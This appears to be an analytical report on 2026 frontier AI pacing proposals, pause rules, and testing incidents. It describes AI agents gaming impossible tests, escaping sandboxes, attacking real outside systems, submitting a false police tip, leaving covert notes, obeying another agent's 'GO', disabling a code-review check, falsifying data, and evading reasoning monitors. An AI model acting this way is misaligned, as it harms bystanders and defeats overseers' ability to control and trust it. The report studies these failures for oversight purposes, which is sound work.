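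Anthropic's larger step was to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

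The other step, which Amodei called an experiment, addresses the use of AI to build better AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a similar wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend it. As in version 3, Anthropic commits to less on its own than it recommends for everyone, with a wait about a sixth to a quarter as long.

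The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated what these steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Step | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
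| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, after every improvement to a model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The group estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods and make up most of the lost time. Waiting after each model has more effect because each wait interrupts the process of using one model to help build the next.

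These estimates depend on a very uncertain model of future progress, and they measure only the effect on pace. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it barely postpones when the next model becomes dangerous. Anthropic could show this by publishing what it improved before the run starts in January.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving towards a canyon in thick fog. He likens Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver ought to stop. Even on the optimistic assumption that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models, he argues, 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

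Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress. Because this is far longer than America's lead over China, he thinks it would probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. His plan also depends on what rivals do. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

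### Limits measured by perplexity

A limit that every leading company accepted would remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also on November 30. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI paused work in August while preparing Astra, and in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its sandbox. It says the September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

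OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. In pretraining, a model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens.

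Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a week earlier that developers commit to limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who prefers it to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

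Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes them.

The most serious problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that this loss doesn't reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit set between their losses would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

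Developers could also make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. A subtler version might go unnoticed. Suppose one token in a hundred belongs to some unimportant group, and a developer trains the model to give those tokens a probability of one in a billion instead of one in ten. The average loss rises by 0.01 × ln(100,000,000), or about 0.18, which raises perplexity by about 20%. The developer could then report a perplexity of 9.6 for a model whose true perplexity is 8. Auditors would have to read the training data and code to find such tricks.

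Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit meant to preserve human oversight could therefore encourage training that makes models harder to control.

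Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under the limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of closed models, a year's worth of progress would take about 23 months (roughly 16 to 34). But Ivanov doubts that the result transfers reliably, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

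Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. Once someone relaxed or broke the limit, companies could use all these methods at once and catch up quickly, and anyone who stole the methods could use them sooner. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into pretraining algorithms. They still support a limit on perplexity alone if a reasonable third party enforces it, because the limit would gain time and other companies could build on it.

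Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These bear more directly on risk, but Anthropic and METR have found them very hard to measure. Perplexity is more useful as an early trigger than as the only limit. If a model's perplexity fell below an agreed figure, its developer could be required to test the other three before continuing. The perplexity score alone would not count as evidence of danger or safety.

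### What a pause rule has to specify

Outsiders can check a pause rule only if they know what triggers it, which activities it stops, who can order and lift it, and what must happen before work resumes. The current rules and proposals cover these points unevenly:

| Rule | Trigger | Scope | Authority | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement | Either of its two indicators | Further development | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
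| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic decided it needed better security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, with no published measure of "better" |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | End of training for a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to make later ones more capable | Anthropic | 14 days |
| OpenAI's shared limits | An agreed level of perplexity, not yet chosen | Not yet settled | Nobody named | Adequate safeguards, not yet defined |

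Anthropic's 14-day wait is the easiest of these to check, but also the most modest. An auditor could compare the date training ended with records of who used the model and for what. Anthropic would still have to define which models advance the frontier and decide whether the wait applies to versions saved partway through training. It would also need a rule for research that improves both safety and capability, since staff could otherwise describe almost any project as safety work.

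A pause of fixed length ends whether or not the safeguards are ready. A condition such as "when the classifiers are better", which Anthropic set for its pause on releases, avoids this problem but lets the company decide what counts as better. A drafter can combine the two by setting a minimum period and a test that the safeguards must pass before work resumes.

Development should be easy to stop and hard to restart. For example, a company could promise to stop training a model, and stop using it for AI research, whenever its monitors missed more than 3 of 300 staged violations. The head of security could order the stop without anyone else's approval. Only the board could lift it, after at least 30 days and after outside testers had repeated the test and published the result. If the company wanted an exception because a rival was less careful, it would have to name the rival and publish its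 evidence before restarting, and keep the monitoring in place.

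## Failures of oversight during testing in 2026

A rule for stopping a model works only if someone notices that the model needs stopping. In 2026, developers repeatedly noticed too late that models they or their partners were testing needed to be stopped. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that models under test had broken into real organizations' computer systems.

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The testers had left out many of the public products' safeguards to see what the models could do without them. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic later extended and partly corrected. Meta acknowledged its case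 in the weeks after OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, including a test of an Anthropic model by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Incident | Task | Missing or faulty safeguard | Who noticed | Time to disclosure | What changed |
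|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Solve hacking exercises without internet access | No monitoring of the models' reasoning; unknown flaws in a service inside the sandbox | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16; OpenAI's own alert came on July 19 | 11 days after agents obtained Hugging Face credentials | Stronger isolation, compulsory monitoring, alerts that page staff |
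| Anthropic's first three cases, from April | Retrieve a flag in what the prompt called a simulation | Internet access left open by mistake; no stated limits on where to look | Anthropic, in a review that OpenAI's disclosure prompted | 3 to 4 months for the earliest; 6 days after discovery | A monitor that blocks actions, stricter sandboxes, rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic's fourth case, January | The same kind of exercise | The same | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | More than 7 months | A search of 481 million transcripts |
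| AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 | Retrieve a flag from a simulated network | AISI had allowed internet access on purpose | AISI | AISI reported it on August 4 | AISI no longer allows access as standard |
| False police tip, July 18 | Invent and carry out tasks on random web pages | Instructions did not forbid submitting forms | Anthropic, on September 28 | 81 days until Anthropic told the police | A new validation step; no live internet access in internal evaluations |

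### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI's problems began two months before the break-in. During training runs in May, agents that had no permission to communicate started leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service, and on May 26 one of them reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff rebuilt it, which incidentally deleted the notes. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the notes or understand what they meant. OpenAI resumed its tests, and by July 8 the agents had restored their notes and internet access.

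Over the following days, agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to their exercises. OpenAI's own alert came 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. The alert concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and staff connected it to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI had made the crucial observation in May but had not passed it on to the people who could have stopped the runs. The company is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run.

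Before the incident, OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from the investigation, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitors it had in July would have worked.

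Axios reports that the agents could also read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. A model with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring meant to catch it. Developers should therefore isolate monitoring systems and their credentials from any system the monitored models can access.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement quickly, but its first account was incomplete. By the end of July it had found that more outside organizations were affected, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published an independent investigation on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Forlini wrote in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had still not disclosed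 everything.

### Impossible tasks

The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed in their notes. Agents that used the most reasoning effort were the main cause of the incident, since some tried increasingly risky strategies when nothing else worked.

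Most of these agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Some agents refused to take part. Another paused because it judged an action unauthorized, then went ahead when a different agent wrote "GO". This is a serious weakness for any safeguard that depends on a model asking permission, because the model has to distinguish a person's approval from another model's encouragement. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

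In Anthropic's fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was also unable to abort its task, and it then broke into outside systems. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution before they run it. This would remove one common reason for models to look outside the exercise, though testers also need to give the model a way to stop and report a problem.

Both companies suspect that training contributed. OpenAI found that the model mainly responsible began probing the limits of its environment more often during one of its training runs, and that training then rewarded some of these attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 real exercises that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave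 to the same degree.

That experiment shows that faulty exercises can produce such behavior, but it does not show that they caused these incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for the worst of its own cases, but it did find that human review had failed. Its automated monitors had correctly flagged some faulty training exercises, and people had dismissed the flags as false alarms.

### Treating the real internet as a simulation

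In July, Anthropic called its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company, gave them access. By Anthropic's account, the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives a similar explanation, that the environment "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it". By then, Anthropic had come to doubt that the model believed it. On September 9, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said they believed.

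Its main evidence came from Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated and never revised that conclusion.

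Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript, varying the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The outputs therefore contained enough information to identify a real system, but the model's interpretation was biased towards continuing.

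Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real. In July, Anthropic had treated this as a hopeful sign about newer models, but in most reruns the same model continued its attack.

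Anthropic now describes the misalignment as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, a willingness to do harm while narrowly pursuing a task. In the four cases, it found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. It thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

The finding about concealment is reassuring, but it doesn't make the models' statements about themselves reliable. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. METR is investigating all four cases under an agreement that gives it wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

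Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this kind of behavior reliably. A monitor should therefore judge whether an action would be acceptable if the target were real, regardless of what the model has written about it.

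In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. This is a clear improvement, but a model that attacks a bystander that often still needs a sealed environment. Before acting, the newer models also stated, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

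### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's September search found no further cases as severe as the four. A month later, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder ones. Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

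In the best-known case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions".

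The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They added that their own safeguards did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide.

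Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. In July, it had notified its testing partner and the affected companies within three days of finding the first incidents. The police complaint is therefore mostly about slow detection, and it is fair. Anthropic is right that the practical harm was minimal, but this was because of a filter on a police website, not anything Anthropic did.

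Most of the October cases are what Anthropic calls "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In these cases, Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

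This is a sensible precaution, but without the web it is hard to realistically test agents that search the web and fill in forms, which are a large part of what Anthropic sells. Replicas of websites can replace only some of the tests that use the live web.

### Testing as a hazardous use

The software developer Willison (2026) wrote on July 30 that the incidents were "turning into something of a pattern". They happened partly because developers tested models without their usual safeguards, on difficult targets and for long periods. Anthropic's four incidents each involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. OpenAI later found that its production setup and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation.

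Developers also run these tests in very large numbers. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a batch of 3,000 runs would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one. But the rate is probably low largely because most environments kept the models contained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in AISI's test, which allowed open internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The tasks differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the second shows how much can depend on containment.

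Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security, and it admits this work left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had reviewed only a sample of most test transcripts, and only after the tests. Its new rules require outside testers to check isolation before every evaluation, state which targets are in scope, and monitor each run live.

Under one of these rules, testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If a sandbox leaks, the first sentence remains a valid instruction, but the second becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated.

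### What the frameworks had foreseen

OpenAI had anticipated in its Preparedness Framework that a model might bypass its sandbox, and the framework requires safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity. However, a company may need to test a new model to learn that it has reached that level, in which case the requirement would not protect anyone during the test.

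The framework mentions collusion between a model and its overseers, but it was less suited to cooperation between agents with separate tasks. In July, such agents shared discoveries and divided the work, so together they were more capable than a test of any single agent would suggest.

Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends partly on a model's access to sensitive assets. The tests in the July report looked safe by that standard because the models ran on separate infrastructure without access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. The danger came from an internet connection that nobody knew was there. Google DeepMind's framework provides for reviews of high-risk internal deployments once a model reaches the framework's stealth level, but it isn't clear that a test counts as a deployment, especially when it runs on a partner's computers.

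The companies had worried that a model might recognize a test and behave better than usual, but in several of these cases a model mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse. Both errors make test results less trustworthy, but only mistaking the real world for a test harms outsiders while the test is running.

The companies' frameworks address catastrophes, and none of these incidents came close to one, but a more capable model could do far more damage through the same gaps. A framework could close the main gap by treating every capability evaluation, wherever it runs, as an internal deployment of a model that has already crossed the threshold being tested. The developer would then need containment and live monitoring before the first run, and could relax them if the model proved less capable than feared.

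## GPT-6 Astra: one model taken through the procedure

Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to apply its Preparedness Framework to GPT-6 Astra, a model with stronger hacking skills than any it had released. Astra was not involved in the break-in. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in any category, and OpenAI released it 27 days after first suspecting it was Critical. OpenAI published enough evidence for outsiders to follow most of the steps.

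| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause, kept its largest training run on hold and promised to revise the framework |
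| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

OpenAI based its first conclusion on a few days of tests and on expert assessments, and published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after reaching it. According to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI also informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI's framework commits it to public disclosure only for major deployments, so it disclosed the danger earlier than it had to.

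### What the pause covered

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the August disclosure in these terms and calls the pause the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

The two-week pause doesn't fit the rule well, however. OpenAI later said it had paused the training after the break-in to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training, and the pause covered other models as well as Astra. The suspicion about Astra led to a different measure. From August 7, OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting, while smaller training runs went ahead.

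Stopping work piece by piece was sensible, because a complete halt would also have stopped the tests OpenAI needed to find out how dangerous the model was. The company also moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. But stopping piece by piece isn't what "halt further development" ordinarily means. OpenAI avoided an open conflict with its own rule because it did not rate Astra Critical until September 1, by which time it considered the safeguards good enough. Four days earlier, it had restarted the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra.

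For 25 days, it was unclear whether Astra was Critical. In that situation, the framework requires extra safeguards but not a halt. Drafters should make the halt begin when the company can no longer rule out that a model has reached the Critical threshold, and should list the work that may continue.

### Evidence that Astra was Critical

To reach the Critical cyber threshold, a model working without human help must be able to exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems or to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets.

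OpenAI first used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%. It was given the source code, a description of each flaw and the change that had fixed it. A flaw counted as fully exploited if one of five attempts succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have learned about these flaws in training, which could have inflated its score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, but recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

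OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier OpenAI model used for comparison, and needed far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results reflect the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders rather than the default product.

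The expert-led assessments matched the threshold's wording most closely. Specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, and let it use up to 64 subagents. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then discovered that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found a way to take over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

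On a strict reading, OpenAI could have argued for a High rating, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. The testing firm Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI was right not to argue for High, since the framework allows a judgment on all the evidence and a mistaken High rating would have been much more dangerous than a mistaken Critical one.

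Later evidence supports the rating. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, which tests whether a model can mount novel attacks on a hardened corporate network. Sol completed none of the 12 tests, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the last one.

A smaller internal test may matter more for human oversight. OpenAI asked Astra to break software similar to the first layer of OpenAI's in-house sandboxes. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, and Sol on one. OpenAI has further barriers behind this layer, but the result explains why it could not leave Astra in the research environment that had failed in July.

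OpenAI also assessed the other two tracked categories. It treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry, where it counted refusals as correct answers so that a cautious model would not look incapable. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above OpenAI's warning level of 80%. Astra stayed below High in AI self-improvement. It solved about 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix.

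### Protection against misuse

Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests in OpenAI's jailbreak test, while Sol refused 59%. The prompts were deliberate attacks, so ordinary users would see very different rates. The comparison also favors Astra, because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognize familiar attacks.

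A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself, because someone who made eight independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI ran this test without its classifiers and account controls, which should stop many of the remaining attacks. Four private red-teaming firms attacked the model and its safeguards together and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

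Restricted access probably does more than refusals to keep the strongest abilities from attackers. In the default product, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, the program for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, so those without access lose a useful tool. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate security work and warned that its safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

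### How Astra behaved

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test around the same kind of exercise. It gave models the hardest hacking tasks and planted "honeypots" in the surrounding systems, tempting targets that a model could attack to cheat. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked them in about 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned task in 1.3% of runs, so in most runs it failed the task and still did not cheat.

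This is encouraging because OpenAI had not trained Astra on honeypots, although it had penalized cheating in other tasks. But the test used only two planted services and one unusual kind of task. OpenAI also found that Astra often reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex and let each model take the next turn. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as seriously misaligned, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. A turn counted as seriously misaligned if a reasonable user would not expect the behavior and would strongly object to it. In one case, Astra changed a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live, then tried to deploy unreviewed code. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

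Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of these tasks, and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Excluding those tasks helps, but it can't account for suspicions that a model did not write down.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests were less reassuring. The institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to insert harmful code into software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how much of this behaviour was due to Astra recognising that the exercises were simulated. In earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly concluded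 that real systems were simulated.

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. In its simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo believes that low rates like Astra's aren't substantial evidence about its alignment, because the testing period was short and the model often recognized tests. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being under evaluation in about half of the samples.

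### A model that is harder to monitor

The most worrying finding, from OpenAI itself, is that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol and has much more control over what it writes, so a monitor that reads the reasoning is less likely to find evidence of misbehavior. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did considerably better. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, and concluded that the danger is probably limited to simpler tasks. The UK institute found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra would succeed.

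OpenAI released Astra anyway, for two main reasons. Most of the bad results came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors, and the alignment tests suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection against a misaligned model and monitoring as an additional layer, so it accepted a reduced ability to monitor Astra given the evidence that the model needed less monitoring.

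That trade would be more convincing if the two kinds of evidence were independent. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the model's written reasoning. A model that reveals less in its reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving any better. The honeypot test avoids this problem because an attack on a planted target is visible whatever the model writes. OpenAI could strengthen the Codex result by having people examine a sample of both models' actions without seeing the reasoning.

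The finding also weakens Astra's "below High" rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra deliberately doing badly in a test. The framework's remedies for this include a cautious upper bound on capability. OpenAI made such an allowance for refusals in biology but describes none for underperformance in its self-improvement tests. There is no evidence that Astra held back in those tests, but an upper bound would have made the rating easier to trust.

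OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behavior carries over to new situations. The card does not give the limit. Developers should state such a limit in their frameworks in advance, because the pressure to move it will be greatest when a finished model slightly exceeds it.

### What "sufficiently minimize" came to mean

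OpenAI had not specified any Critical safeguards before the summer of 2026, but it already had some useful protections from earlier releases, including misuse classifiers, vetted access for defenders and monitoring of many training runs. It added stronger isolation after the July break-in. Once it suspected Astra was Critical, it monitored every use of the model with tools, encrypted saved versions of it and paused work that did not comply. By the time it released Astra, it had introduced the alignment gate for internal use and extended its misalignment monitoring to customers.

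On September 1, OpenAI published its requirements for safeguards on a Critical cyber model. The safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model against hardened systems, and they must rapidly detect and contain dangerous actions that the model takes on its own. These are good aims, but OpenAI published them in the same post where it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders could not hold the company to a standard it had set beforehand.

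In practice, "sufficiently minimize" meant several layers of protection, no serious jailbreak found by the outside firms, and better behavior than Sol's. The comparison with Sol is the weakest of the three, because Sol was one of the models involved in the break-in and Astra can do more damage when it misbehaves. If Astra causes half as many incidents but each is more than twice as harmful, total harm goes up. OpenAI also admits that its monitor for customers may miss misaligned behavior or intervene only after the harm has occurred. On some interfaces, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the task.

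Set against the text of the framework, the record is mixed:

| What the framework asks for | What OpenAI did | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Start on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Tightened controls weeks before the rating | Met |
| Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Stopped only the work that fell short of new requirements | Met only on a generous reading |
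| Protect a Critical model during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring | Met, by OpenAI's account |
| Set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard | Published results without the thresholds | Outsiders can't tell |
| Advisers recommend, leadership decides | Reported both steps | Met, but the advisers' reasoning is private |
| Update the framework before any model becomes Critical | Published no new version | Not met |

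*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argued that the framework's text does not guarantee any mitigation practices. Astra's release supports that reading of the text but reflects better on the company, which delayed profitable work and built protections that the framework did not specifically require. However, most of these measures were choices that OpenAI's leaders made in August, and other leaders, or the same ones under more pressure, could have chosen to do less.

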